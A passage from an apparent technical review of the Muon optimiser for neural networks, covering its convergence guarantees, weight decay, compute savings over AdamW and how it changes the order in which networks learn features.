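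Boissin and colleagues suggest that their target is too strict. When a step's spectral norm is capped, the best step for an ordinary matrix has every singular value at the cap, but requiring this of a convolution with small filters can exclude better steps. Muon-C equalises the singular values at only nine frequencies, which leaves more freedom, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same task. Classification and image generation may also differ, since Boissin and colleagues found that ordinary Muon approximates an equalised convolution better for some gradient distributions than for others.

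### Where symmetry and the modular norm disagree

The table compares the update directions that follow from the modular norm with those that the symmetry principle allows.

| Layer | Modular norm | Symmetry principle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden matrix | polar factor | any rule that changes only singular values |
| Embedding | row-norm | row-norm, spectral or hybrid |
| Output head | polar factor | row-norm, spectral or hybrid, all centred |
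| SwiGLU matrices | polar factor | row-norm, spectral or hybrid |
| 3×3 convolution | polar factor at each of nine positions | does not single out one rule |

Lau and Su object that the modular norm offers no clear criterion for choosing each layer's norm. Their own principle has a similar gap, because it usually allows several rules and leaves the choice between them to experiment. It also doesn't determine step sizes. In the Qwen-style model with row-norm updates, the learning rate for the embeddings was 100 times the rate for the head, while in the Gemma-style model the two were equal. The modular norm does set relative step sizes, and Lau and Su suggest combining its scaling with directions based on symmetry. They tested neither this combination nor the plain polar factor on the output head.

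Qing and Li tested the modular norm's direction for convolutions, which treats the nine filter positions separately. With matched updates, this rule had an FID of 22.28 at 40,000 steps, almost the same as ordinary Muon's and much worse than Muon-C's 9.87. By the end of training, its FID was 3.49, almost the same as Muon-C's 3.47 and much better than ordinary Muon's 3.83. It guarantees only 1/9 of the ideal decrease, the lowest fraction of the three rules, so the guarantees don't predict the final ranking.

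Symmetry doesn't give a reason to choose between these three rules either. Shifting the filter's positions in a circle reorders the channel matrices, and ordinary Muon and the rule based on positions reorder their updates in the same way. In the frequency domain, the same shift only multiplies each matrix by a complex number of size one, which the polar factor preserves. All three rules therefore satisfy U(g·D) = g·U(D) for such shifts. Qing and Li use the symmetry of convolution to arrive at the frequencies, but the case for updating them separately depends on a norm, as the modular-norm approach does.

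### What larger experiments need to test

Lau and Su's largest model has 3.5 billion weights, and they trained all four of their models on fewer tokens than is usually recommended based on scaling laws. Training a model of one of these sizes for longer, with each optimiser tuned separately, would show whether the gains last or mostly reflect faster early progress.

The four models also use separate matrices for the embeddings and the output head, while many language models use one matrix for both. *AF-Muon* (2026) treats the shared matrix as a separate case because it receives sparse gradients from looking up input tokens and dense ones from scoring every possible output token. Adding one vector to every row of a shared matrix would also change the network's inputs, so the argument for centring no longer applies.

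For convolutions, Qing and Li list full-resolution ImageNet and larger filters among the tests still to be done. Their image generators worked only at 32×32 pixels, and their classifiers used a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

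## What convergence guarantees do these update rules have, and how much training do they save?

The argument for the polar factor concerns a single step, but a convergence theorem has to cover a whole run and give the number of steps needed to reach a stated goal. For Muon, that goal is usually a small gradient rather than a low training loss.

### From one step to a whole run

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon*, assume that the gradient can't change too fast as the weights move. They measure the weights' movement by its spectral norm, and the gradient's change by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

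nuclear norm of the gradient's change ≤ L* × spectral norm of the weights' change

Suppose every step follows the polar factor of the exact gradient with learning rate α. Each step then lowers the loss by at least αD − L*α²/2, where D is the nuclear norm of the gradient. The total decrease can't exceed Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up T steps shows that the average of D over the run is at most

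Δ/(αT) + L*α/2

With the best α, this bound is √(2L*Δ/T), so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps. The bound is on an average over the run, so at least one point must have a gradient that small, but the last point might not.

When the gradients come from random batches, the proof also assumes their variance is bounded, and it uses momentum to average out the noise. The bound then falls only as T^(−1/4), the same rate as for SGD, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps.

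Shen and colleagues also prove a version under the more usual assumption, which measures both changes by the Frobenius norm and has its own constant, L. Under that assumption, Muon's guarantee is no better than gradient descent's and may be worse. Any theoretical advantage therefore depends on how L* compares with L.

### Approximate polar factors

These theorems assume exact polar factors, but Muon approximates them with five rounds of its polynomial. *Beyond the Ideal* (2025) treats the difference as a bounded error in each update. The same error adds a term to the bound in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025).

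In *Convergence of Practical Muon with Finite Newton–Schulz Iterations and Nesterov Momentum*, Peng, Wang and Yu (2026) prove the T^(−1/4) rate for the average Frobenius norm of the gradient without comparing the update with the polar factor. Their proof covers a separate update for every layer. Muon first divides the momentum by its Frobenius norm, so all singular values lie between 0 and 1. The five Newton–Schulz rounds then multiply each singular value by a factor between 0.68 and about 485, and no result exceeds 1.25. The update therefore always has a substantial component along the momentum and never becomes too large, which is enough for the proof. In *Convergence of Practical Muon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the same rate with weight decay included.

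Such proofs are limited because they would also work for a much simpler rule. Roy and Chakraborty (2026) use similar bounds in *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization* and point out that zero Newton–Schulz rounds would satisfy them too. With zero rounds, the update is the momentum divided by its Frobenius norm, so a 30:1 ratio between two singular values stays 30:1. A theorem that covers this rule can't explain what Muon gains by making the singular values more equal.

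Wang, Wu and colleagues claim an advantage over AdamW because their bound is better than the best known AdamW bound by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. However, the AdamW bound applies to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If all the entries are equally large, that sum is √d times the Frobenius norm, and the two bounds agree. The advantage therefore holds only for gradients with a few dominant entries, and even then it is an advantage in the upper limits, not necessarily in actual speed.

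In practice, the approximation seems to do little harm to training. According to *Aurora* (2026), earlier work found that more accurate polar factors improve training, but the gains soon diminish.

### Noise and fixed momentum

Taking the polar factor of a noisy gradient can change where training settles. For a single weight, the polar factor is the gradient's sign. Suppose we use the squared error to estimate the mean of data that equal 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise. The mean is 1, where SGD's steps cancel on average because the rare gradients are nine times as large as the common ones. The sign rule ignores the gradients' size, so without momentum and with one example per step, it moves the estimate down nine times for every move up, and the estimate drifts towards 0.

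Larger batches and momentum average several gradients before the sign is taken, which reduces the imbalance without removing it. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) proves that on skewed data, Muon with fixed momentum fails to converge to the mean for almost every batch size, even if the learning rate shrinks to zero. It also proves that, for a class of problems that includes this one, the average squared distance from the solution is at most a constant times (1/batch size + learning rate), so the error is small when the batch is large and the learning rate is small.

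This doesn't contradict the T^(−1/4) theorems, because in those theorems the momentum coefficient μ approaches one as the planned run gets longer, with 1 − μ proportional to 1/√T. Momentum averages over roughly 1/(1 − μ) steps, so a run 100 times longer averages over ten times as many gradients. With μ fixed at 0.95, the average covers about 20 steps however long the run is.

Li and Tan (2026), in *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations*, ask whether the gradient becomes small at the end of training and not just on average. Even without noise, it can fail to do so. For example, on the loss w²/2, every update has the same length, so a weight that starts half a step above zero jumps to half a step below zero and back forever.

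Implementations add a small constant to the Frobenius norm before dividing by it, which makes the steps shrink near a solution. Li and Tan prove that, without noise, the gradient then goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough. With PyTorch's constant of 10⁻⁷, μ = 0.95 and L = 1, their proof requires a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹² or less. They show that much larger rates also work near the solution of a simple quadratic, though by the same formula these are still below 10⁻⁸. With noise, their proof requires a falling learning rate and rising momentum.

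The table lists the assumptions behind each guarantee.

| Theorem | Update analysed | Main assumption | Noise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | exact polar factor | smooth in either norm | yes | average gradient falls as T^(−1/4) |
| Peng and colleagues | Newton–Schulz | smooth in Frobenius norm, less so where gradients are large | yes | average gradient falls as T^(−1/4) |
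| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Newton–Schulz, weight decay | smooth in Frobenius norm | yes | average gradient falls as T^(−1/4) |
| Li and Tan | Newton–Schulz | smooth in Frobenius norm | yes | gradient goes to zero, with no power-law rate at every step |
| Roy and Chakraborty | Newton–Schulz | very wide network, one hidden layer | no | training loss reaches any target |

Only the last row guarantees a low loss for a neural network, and that guarantee is for the kernel regime. For 1,000 examples, the theorem requires more than 10³¹ hidden units. Its bound on the number of steps grows as one over the square root of the target loss, so a target 100 times lower can take ten times as many steps, with a learning rate ten times smaller. Gradient descent's steps shrink with the gradient, so its guarantee for the same type of network needs only a fixed number of extra steps for each tenfold reduction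 in the loss. Roy and Chakraborty state that their result doesn't show a speed-up over gradient descent. In their experiments, which used far narrower networks, all 30 runs reached the target loss.

### The limit set by weight decay

Weight decay changes the problem that Muon solves. In an example with one weight, the loss is (w − 3)²/2 and each step subtracts α × (sign of the gradient + λw). If λ = 0.5 and w starts at zero, the weight rises to 2 and stops short of the minimum at 3, because the sign is −1 and λw is +1, so they cancel. If λ = 0.1, the two terms would cancel only at w = 10, so the weight reaches 3 and hovers around it. Adding an ordinary penalty of 0.1·w²/2 to the loss would move the minimum to 2.73. Muon's weight decay therefore acts as a hard limit at 1/λ, and doesn't affect the solution if the minimum lies within that limit.

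Chen and colleagues prove the matrix version for exact polar factors. Under suitable conditions on the learning rate, Muon converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

minimise the loss, with the spectral norm of each matrix at most 1/λ

At a KKT point, no small move within the limit lowers the loss to first order, though the point need not be a global minimum. A score measures how far the weights are from meeting this condition, and it is zero at a KKT point. The lowest expected score in T steps is at most of order 1/√T plus a noise term, which only larger batches reduce.

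If a matrix starts outside the limit, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − αλ. With α = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the excess halves within about 350 steps. Once the matrix is within the limit, further updates keep it there.

Muon with weight decay therefore limits training to networks whose hidden matrices stretch no vector by more than a factor of 1/λ, which is a smaller hypothesis class than the architecture defines. This could matter for generalisation guarantees, many of which need a limit on spectral norms. But with λ = 0.1, ten layers together could still stretch a vector by a factor of ten billion.

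Wang, Wu and colleagues disagree with this description, arguing that Muon still optimises the original loss. They describe weight decay as a penalty whose strength is proportional to the size of the gradient, so it disappears where the gradient does. The two results are compatible because they concern different amounts of weight decay. In the theorem by Wang, Wu and colleagues, λ shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), while the distance the weights can travel grows as T^(1/4). The limit therefore moves away as fast as the weights can approach it, as in the example with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the gradient stays at −1 and the penalty never disappears.

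### When Muon should beat gradient descent

The same constants L* and L help determine when Muon has the better theoretical guarantee. One step of steepest descent in the spectral norm is guaranteed to lower the loss by at least D²/(2L*), and one step of gradient descent by at least F²/(2L), where F is the Frobenius norm of the gradient. D is never smaller than F and L* is never smaller than L, so the spectral norm gives the larger guaranteed decrease only when D²/F² exceeds L*/L.

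For a linear layer with squared error, Shen and colleagues show that L*/L is the sum of the squared singular values of the matrix whose columns are the inputs, divided by the largest squared singular value. This ratio is 1 if all inputs lie on one line through the origin, and large if they spread evenly in all directions. It was 1.41 for 1,000 MNIST images and 224 for Gaussian noise of the same dimensions.

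The earlier example gradient, with one singular value of 3 and 99 of 0.1, has a D² of about 166 and an F² of about 10. The spectral rule's guaranteed decrease for this gradient is about 12 times gradient descent's with inputs like MNIST, but about 13 times smaller than gradient descent's with Gaussian inputs. Muon should therefore do best when the gradient has many comparable singular values but the layer's inputs are concentrated in a few directions. Shen and colleagues say that Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) gave a condition of this form and showed that it holds in deep networks and transformer training.

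Shen and colleagues' experiment with linear classifiers agreed with the prediction. They tuned gradient descent, Adam and Muon separately. On MNIST images, Muon was modestly faster than the other two with the ten true classes, and more clearly faster with 100 random classes, where the weight matrix can have a higher rank. On Gaussian inputs, Muon was slower than both.

Less is known theoretically about when Muon should beat Adam. Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Ma and colleagues, which shows that the number of steps Muon needs for matrix factorisation and linear transformers doesn't depend on the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature. This lets Muon outperform both gradient descent and Adam on these problems. Both are simplified models, and no comparable theorem covers the networks that developers train with Muon.

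### How large a step each direction tolerates

L and L* describe the worst case over all possible weights. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Allocation*, instead measured the curvature of a transformer's loss during training. At checkpoints of a language model with 64 million weights, they split the momentum of each matrix into its singular directions. For each direction, they estimated the step that would lower the loss most on data not used to compute the gradient. If the loss along a direction is locally a parabola, this step is the slope divided by the curvature.

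For example, suppose the strongest direction has slope 1 and curvature 100, and a weaker one has slope 0.05 and curvature 1. The best steps are 0.01 in the strongest direction and 0.05 in the weaker one. Gradient descent instead moves 20 times as far in the strongest direction as in the weaker one. Muon moves equally far in both, which is closer to the best allocation, but its step in the weaker direction is still relatively too small.

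The strongest direction tolerated only steps nearly ten times smaller than most other directions could take, and Muon's tuned learning rate matched the best step size for that direction. Adam's step sizes fell between those of gradient descent and Muon. This pattern appeared within a few hundred training steps and then stayed stable, and it also appeared in a run with AdamW. Wu and colleagues conclude that Muon trains faster because it moves further in the many weak directions, rather than because it controls the spectral norm.

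The researchers measured each direction separately, so the estimates leave out how simultaneous steps in many directions affect each other. To test the idea, they built SAMuon, which keeps Muon's step in the strongest direction and gradually enlarges the others by a tuned factor. They trained language models with AdamW, Muon and SAMuon, using a version of Muon called Scion.

The table gives the final loss on held-out text and the share of tokens SAMuon saved in reaching Muon's loss. The last column gives a rough estimate of the share Muon saved over AdamW, assuming that equal reductions in loss require the same percentage increase in tokens. For example, in the 1-billion-weight model with small batches, SAMuon's loss was 0.0137 lower than Muon's, and it saved 13.3% of the tokens. Muon's loss was 0.0348 lower than AdamW's, so it would have saved about 30%.

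| Weights | Sequences per batch | AdamW | Muon | SAMuon | SAMuon's saving over Muon | Muon's saving over AdamW (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1,024 | 3.211 | 3.162 | 3.144 | 20.3% | 44% |
| 124 million | 4,096 | 3.305 | 3.195 | 3.166 | 24.0% | 64% |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 3.030 | 2.984 | 2.964 | 17.7% | 37% |
| 300 million | 2,048 | 3.066 | 2.994 | 2.971 | 18.8% | 48% |
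| 1 billion | 1,024 | 2.760 | 2.725 | 2.711 | 13.3% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 2.807 | 2.741 | 2.722 | 15.6% | 44% |

At a fixed batch size, both savings shrink as the models grow. This could be due to model size or to the tuning, because Wu and colleagues tuned every optimiser only on the smallest model and transferred the settings to the others. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed. The learning-rate schedule came from earlier work that tuned it for Muon, which may have put AdamW at a disadvantage.

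### How much compute Muon saves

The best-known figure for training savings comes from Liu and colleagues (2025), who reported that Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, this comparison used dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion weights. Crawshaw and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues also used Muon to train a model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens, but the factor of two comes from the smaller models.

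A doubling of efficiency corresponds to a saving of 50%, which is within the table's range of estimates. The range is wide because the saving depends on the conditions of the comparison, including batch size, which has a large effect. When batches grew from 1,024 to 4,096 sequences with the same total number of tokens, the loss of the smallest model rose by 0.095 with AdamW but only by 0.033 with Muon. Muon's advantage will therefore be smaller in benchmarks that use small batches.

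Wu and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who found that optimisers like Muon gain most early in training, and that these gains are hardest to keep when a model trains on far more tokens than its size calls for. But long training doesn't always remove the advantage. The smallest model in the table trained on about four times the usually recommended number of tokens, and Muon kept a clear lead.

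The savings in time are also smaller than the savings in tokens, because each step takes longer. In the 1-billion-weight model, computing the approximate polar factors took roughly a tenth of Muon's time per step. SAMuon's steps took 7.4% longer than Muon's, so it used 13.3% fewer tokens but saved only about 7% of the time. A simplified version that treats only the strongest direction separately saved the same share of tokens with small batches, and its steps took only 0.5% longer than Muon's.

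### Large models trained with Muon

Several of the largest models with published training methods were trained with Muon. Li and Tan name Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model trained with a variant called MuonClip. Wang, Wu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) also list DeepSeek-V4 as a model that uses Muon, but they warn that Muon, though faster, loses gradient descent's simplicity bias.

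In August 2026, Do and colleagues looked at the top of a ranking of language models. Wherever the developers had disclosed the optimiser, it was AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, with Muon and its variants clearly overrepresented. Developers who keep their methods secret may choose differently. We also can't tell from adoption how much compute Muon saved, since measuring that would require training the same model again with a well-tuned AdamW.

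### Is the spectral norm the best choice in practice?

*Ky Fan Norms and Beyond* (2025) compares Muon (spectral norm) with normalised SGD (Frobenius norm) and Neon (nuclear norm), and finds that Muon works best. It notes that existing theorems don't predict this, because the gradient shrinks at the same rate for Muon and normalised SGD.

Crawshaw and colleagues don't test this choice in their study of Muon variants, because all their variants use the spectral norm for each hidden matrix. Their optimiser MuonMax, which is less sensitive to the learning rate than Muon, combines the largest spectral norm among the hidden matrices with an Adam-based norm for the remaining weights, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They found this combination by exploring alternatives rather than deriving it from the architecture. MuonMax needs the nuclear norm of every layer's momentum before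 it can update any layer. Reusing the previous step's values barely changes performance and avoids most of the extra work, so a step takes only about 5% longer than with Muon.

SAMuon had a lower loss than Muon in every comparison, which is more direct evidence that the polar factor isn't the ideal update. Steepest descent in the spectral norm takes an equal step in every singular direction, but SAMuon's steps differ in size. Wu and colleagues based the profile of step sizes on measurements from two small models, with 64 million and 124 million weights, and have no theory that predicts it.

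## How does the update rule change what the network learns?

Many networks can fit the same training data, so an update rule such as Muon can change which one training finds, as well as how quickly it gets there. In the earlier linear example with input (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent ended at the weights (1, 2) and Adam at (5/3, 5/3). The architecture also affects which function training finds, even when it leaves the hypothesis class unchanged.

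### The same functions, different solutions

Replacing each of the two weights with a product, β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂, gives a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input by its own pair of weights and sums the results. It can compute every linear function and no others, so it has the same hypothesis class as the linear model.

Gradient descent still ends somewhere else. The gradient for u₁ contains v₁ as a factor, and the gradient for v₁ contains u₁. If the two start equal, then with very small steps each coefficient grows at the rate

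2 × (target − output) × (its input) × (its current value)

Both coefficients grow by compounding, and β₂ compounds twice as fast as β₁ because its input is twice as large. If all four weights start at 0.01, both coefficients start at 0.0001. By the time β₂ has grown by a factor of about 25,000, β₁ has grown only by the square root of that, about 158, so training ends with (β₁, β₂) near (0.016, 2.49). With smaller starting weights, it ends closer to (0, 2.5), the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values.

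The sign rule, which is Adam without its running averages, moves every weight by the same amount, so both coefficients grow together in either architecture.

| Update rule | Linear model | Diagonal network, tiny start |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | (0, 2.5) |
| Sign rule | (1.67, 1.67) | (1.67, 1.67) |

All four results have zero training error. The implicit bias therefore depends on both the architecture and the update rule.

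Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved a similar result for classification with two classes that a linear function can separate. They used the exponential loss, e^(−label × output), which keeps falling as label × output grows, so the weights grow forever. Under some conditions, the direction of the weights converges to that of the shortest weight vector that gives label × output ≥ 1 on every training example, or at least to that of a stationary point of this minimisation problem.

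The effect of short weights on the learned function depends on the architecture. In a two-layer diagonal network, the shortest weights with product β have |u| = |v| = √|β|, and their squares add up to 2|β|. Keeping the weights short therefore keeps the sum of the absolute coefficients small, which tends to make many of them zero. With L layers, the smallest sum of squared weights for each coefficient is L·|β|^(2/L). The coefficients (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give a total of 4 with two layers, but with three layers they give 6 and about 4.8, so keeping the weights short favours having few non-zero coefficients more strongly in deeper networks.

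In a fully connected linear network with one output, the shortest weights give the smallest ordinary length of β at any depth, so depth doesn't change the function learned. A linear convolutional network behaves like a diagonal one after a Fourier transform, because convolution acts on each frequency separately. Gradient descent then tends to find functions that use few frequencies. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), all three types of network start at the same coefficients but follow different paths.

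The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction, so a separate guarantee has to establish both. It also requires filters as wide as the whole input. Practical convolutional networks use much smaller filters, which Gunasekar and colleagues say can change the bias.

### Why matrix factorisation favours low rank

The same reasoning applies to a network that multiplies two weight matrices, with singular values in place of coefficients. If the matrices P and Q have a fixed product PQᵀ, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice the nuclear norm of that product. A matrix with a small nuclear norm tends to have few non-zero singular values, and so low rank.

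*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 conjecture that, for squared error, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm if the starting weights and steps are infinitesimally small. A later proof requires the measurements to satisfy an additional condition.

A condition like this is needed because the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm does not always have the lowest rank. In the earlier 2×2 example, the first row was (1, 2) and the second row started with 3. Filling in the missing entry with 6 gives a rank-one matrix with a nuclear norm of about 7.1, while filling it in with 1 gives a rank-two matrix with a nuclear norm of 5.

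The order of learning offers a more direct explanation. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) summarises earlier work on how gradient descent with small starting weights builds up the rank one step at a time, starting with the strongest direction. If that direction alone can fit the data, the error disappears before the others have time to grow.

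### Each norm has its own margin

A classifier's margin is the smallest value of label × output over the training examples when its weights have norm one, so it depends on which norm we use. In their paper on optimisation geometry, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that for a linear model with exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm converges to the largest possible margin in that norm. This holds from any starting point, as long as the steps are small enough.

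*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends this to several classes, where the weights form a matrix. Spectral descent, which is Muon with exact polar factors and no momentum, maximises the margin in the spectral norm. The sign rule and Adam maximise it in the norm given by the largest absolute entry.

For example, suppose a classifier multiplies each entry of a 2×2 input matrix by the matching weight and adds the results. The only training example is diag(2, 1), with label +1. Gradient descent moves the weights towards a multiple of diag(2, 1), and spectral descent moves them towards a multiple of the identity. On the new input diag(1, −1.5), the weights diag(2, 1) give +0.5 and the identity gives −0.5, so the two classifiers predict opposite labels.

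The bias also appears at different speeds under different update rules. For spectral descent with a decreasing learning rate, the gap to the best margin shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, and for Adam at least as fast as 1/t^(1/3). For ordinary gradient descent, the rate is only 1/ln t. Ignoring constants, these rates give gaps of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.07 after a million steps.

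*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the steepest-descent result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. But the result depends on the type of loss. Gunasekar and colleagues found that with squared error, the solution can depend on the step size, and even tiny steps may not lead to the fit closest to the starting point in the chosen norm.

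### Muon learns strong and weak features together

The margin theorems describe where training ends up after a very long time. Muon also changes the order in which a network learns features, which can affect the result much earlier. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse this order in a two-layer linear network. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the weights start close to zero, and the weights' singular directions already match those of the task. Each singular direction is then a separate feature, and its strength is its singular value s in the relationship between inputs and targets.

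Let σ be how much of a feature the network has learned, so σ starts near zero and ends at s. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, σ grows at the rate

2σ(s − σ)

Under gradient descent, a feature of strength s grows exponentially early in training, at a rate proportional to s, so the time to learn it is roughly proportional to 1/s. Spectral descent instead raises the feature's singular value in both weight matrices at the same constant speed, whatever the feature's strength. Taking that speed as 1, both singular values equal t after time t, so their product is t², which reaches s at time √s.

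The table shows how much the network has learned of two features with strengths 4 and 1, starting from σ = 0.001. The time units of the two rules aren't comparable, because they depend on the learning rates.

| Time | Gradient descent, strength 4 | Gradient descent, strength 1 | Spectral descent, strength 4 | Spectral descent, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
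| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |

Gradient descent finishes learning the strong feature before it has made much progress on the weak one. In between, it slows down near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the loss can still fall. Spectral descent is faster because it avoids this delay, but it finishes the weak feature first, at time 1, when the network has learned only a quarter of the strong one.

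Dragutinović and colleagues call the order in which gradient descent learns features a simplicity bias, because the network passes through solutions of rank one, then rank two, and so on. If the strong feature is a real pattern and the weak one is noise, stopping gradient descent early, at time 2, keeps nearly all of the pattern and 5% of the noise. Spectral descent has no comparable stopping time, because it never learns more of the strong feature than of the weak one until it has fully learned the weak one.

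If training continues to the end, both rules learn both features completely and the two networks compute the same function. The rules can produce a lasting difference only if more than one function fits the data.

The assumption about matching directions is less restrictive than it looks, because Rhee and colleagues found that Muon aligns the directions early in training when the starting weights are small and random. Their argument combines calculations in simple cases with experiments, and they say it isn't a rigorous proof.

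### Three tasks where the order matters

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences with a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits. They added a bright pixel to every training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so the network could identify the digit from either its shape or the pixel. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel, and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

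With the pixel at full brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the shape for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, on images where the two cues disagreed, the SGD network mostly followed the shape and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. Both networks contained information about both cues, so the optimiser changed how much the network relied on each cue rather than whether it had learned them.

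When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, but Muon did better as the pixel got brighter. This fits the theory, because SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which helps when that feature is the digit's shape and hurts when it is the pixel. The comparison uses each optimiser's best point during training, which a developer could find only by testing on images without the misleading pixel.

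The second task has seven input domains and seven output domains, as a simplified model of a network that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network must map each number to the same output vector regardless of the input and output domains. Each domain has its own linear layer, and all share a hidden layer. The training data cover only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain.

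SGD and spectral descent both fitted the 14 combinations perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave correct outputs for the other 35. Its hidden layer had a rank of about four, the smallest that can solve the task. The hidden layer trained with spectral descent had a much higher effective rank, which measures how many singular directions carry substantial weight.

The explanation is again speed. If all the domains share one representation, every training combination updates the same weights, so under gradient descent the shared solution grows faster than separate solutions for each combination. Taking the polar factor removes this speed advantage.

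The third experiment used full Muon and a transformer with two layers of two attention heads each. The task was to predict sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in steps of fixed size, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 for steps of +2. Training covered steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The network trained with SGD predicted sequences with steps of −2 almost as well as those with steps of +2, while the network trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that Muon develops all the heads at once, so that different heads learn related rules separately. They prove that, in a simplified form of attention without the softmax, Muon develops all the heads at once, whereas gradient descent develops one at a time.

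This third result depends on the setup of the main experiment, which used squared error and a network without normalisation or multilayer perceptrons. SGD also failed on the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), added layer normalisation, or added multilayer perceptrons. Practical language models have all three, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that SGD would generalise better than Muon in them.

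Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen step. On a diagonal linear network, the sign rule follows the same path as spectral descent, so Adam probably also lacks gradient descent's simplicity bias. Developers of large language models usually choose between AdamW and Muon, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train such models with SGD. Switching from AdamW to Muon may therefore give up less than the comparisons with SGD suggest.

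### Rare classes benefit

A weak feature may be noise, but it may also represent a class or fact that seldom occurs in the training data. If a common feature has strength 1 and a rare one 0.01, gradient descent takes about 100 times as long to learn the rare feature as the common one. Spectral descent finishes learning the rare feature in a tenth of the time it needs for the common one.

According to Dragutinović and colleagues, two studies from 2025 found this benefit in practice. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues compared optimisers on image and text data with unbalanced classes, and networks trained with Muon learned the classes more evenly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others, and the transformers did better with Muon than with Adam.

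Vasudeva and colleagues also tested a misleading cue that was present in 99% of the training examples. Networks trained with Muon learned the task fastest, and the team concluded that balanced learning improves generalisation. Their result is compatible with the pixel experiment because their cue was the dominant feature, like a bright pixel.

Rare facts and faint misleading cues both appear as weak directions in the gradient, so the update rule cannot distinguish them. Whether it helps to learn strong and weak directions at similar rates therefore depends on the data, and a theorem about the optimiser alone cannot establish it.

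### Small batches can restore the order

The theory of parallel learning uses exact gradients, but *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, October 2026) showed that noise from small batches can change the result. For a single direction, spectral descent takes the sign of the gradient, so without noise, two directions with gradients of 0.1 and 0.4 both get a step of 1. If the batch adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is often wrong, and more often for the smaller gradient. The average steps are then about 0.08 and 0.31, almost in proportion to the true gradients.

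With strong noise, the learned strength σ of a feature in a two-layer linear network grows on average at a rate proportional to √σ·(s − σ), where s is the feature's true strength. The time to learn the feature is proportional to 1/√s, so a feature of strength 4 takes half as long as one of strength 1. Gradient descent also learns the stronger feature first, and separates the two more clearly. With strong noise, the separation increases with depth, and the growth formula for very deep networks approaches that of gradient descent in a two-layer network.

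However, noise doesn't fully restore gradient descent's implicit bias. In a diagonal network with L layers and tiny initial weights, the noisy sign rule finds the fit with the smallest sum of |β|^(1 + 1/L). In the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, the two-layer solution is about (0.56, 2.22), between the noiseless sign rule's (1.67, 1.67) and gradient descent's (0, 2.5). With 20 layers, the second coefficient would be about a million times the first, so the solution would be almost the same as gradient descent's.

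Jacobs and Burkholz tested this in a 20-layer diagonal network on a target with only five non-zero coefficients. When each step used the full dataset, the sign rule reached a low training loss but spread the weight over many coefficients and did not recover the target. With small batches, or with artificial noise added to full-batch gradients, it recovered the five coefficients.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches led to weights with a lower effective rank. The effective rank of the product of the matrices that control attention was about 42% higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate increased too. A lower rank also doesn't prove that a network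 generalises better.

Small batches don't always help. In the routing task with seven domains, each batch contained 14 examples, and spectral descent still failed on the unseen combinations. The theory assumes that noise is independent in every direction and has a variance proportional to the loss, but the noise from real batches may not behave this way.

If Jacobs and Burkholz are right, speed and simplicity conflict, because the simplicity bias should be weakest with large batches, where Muon's estimated savings over AdamW were largest.

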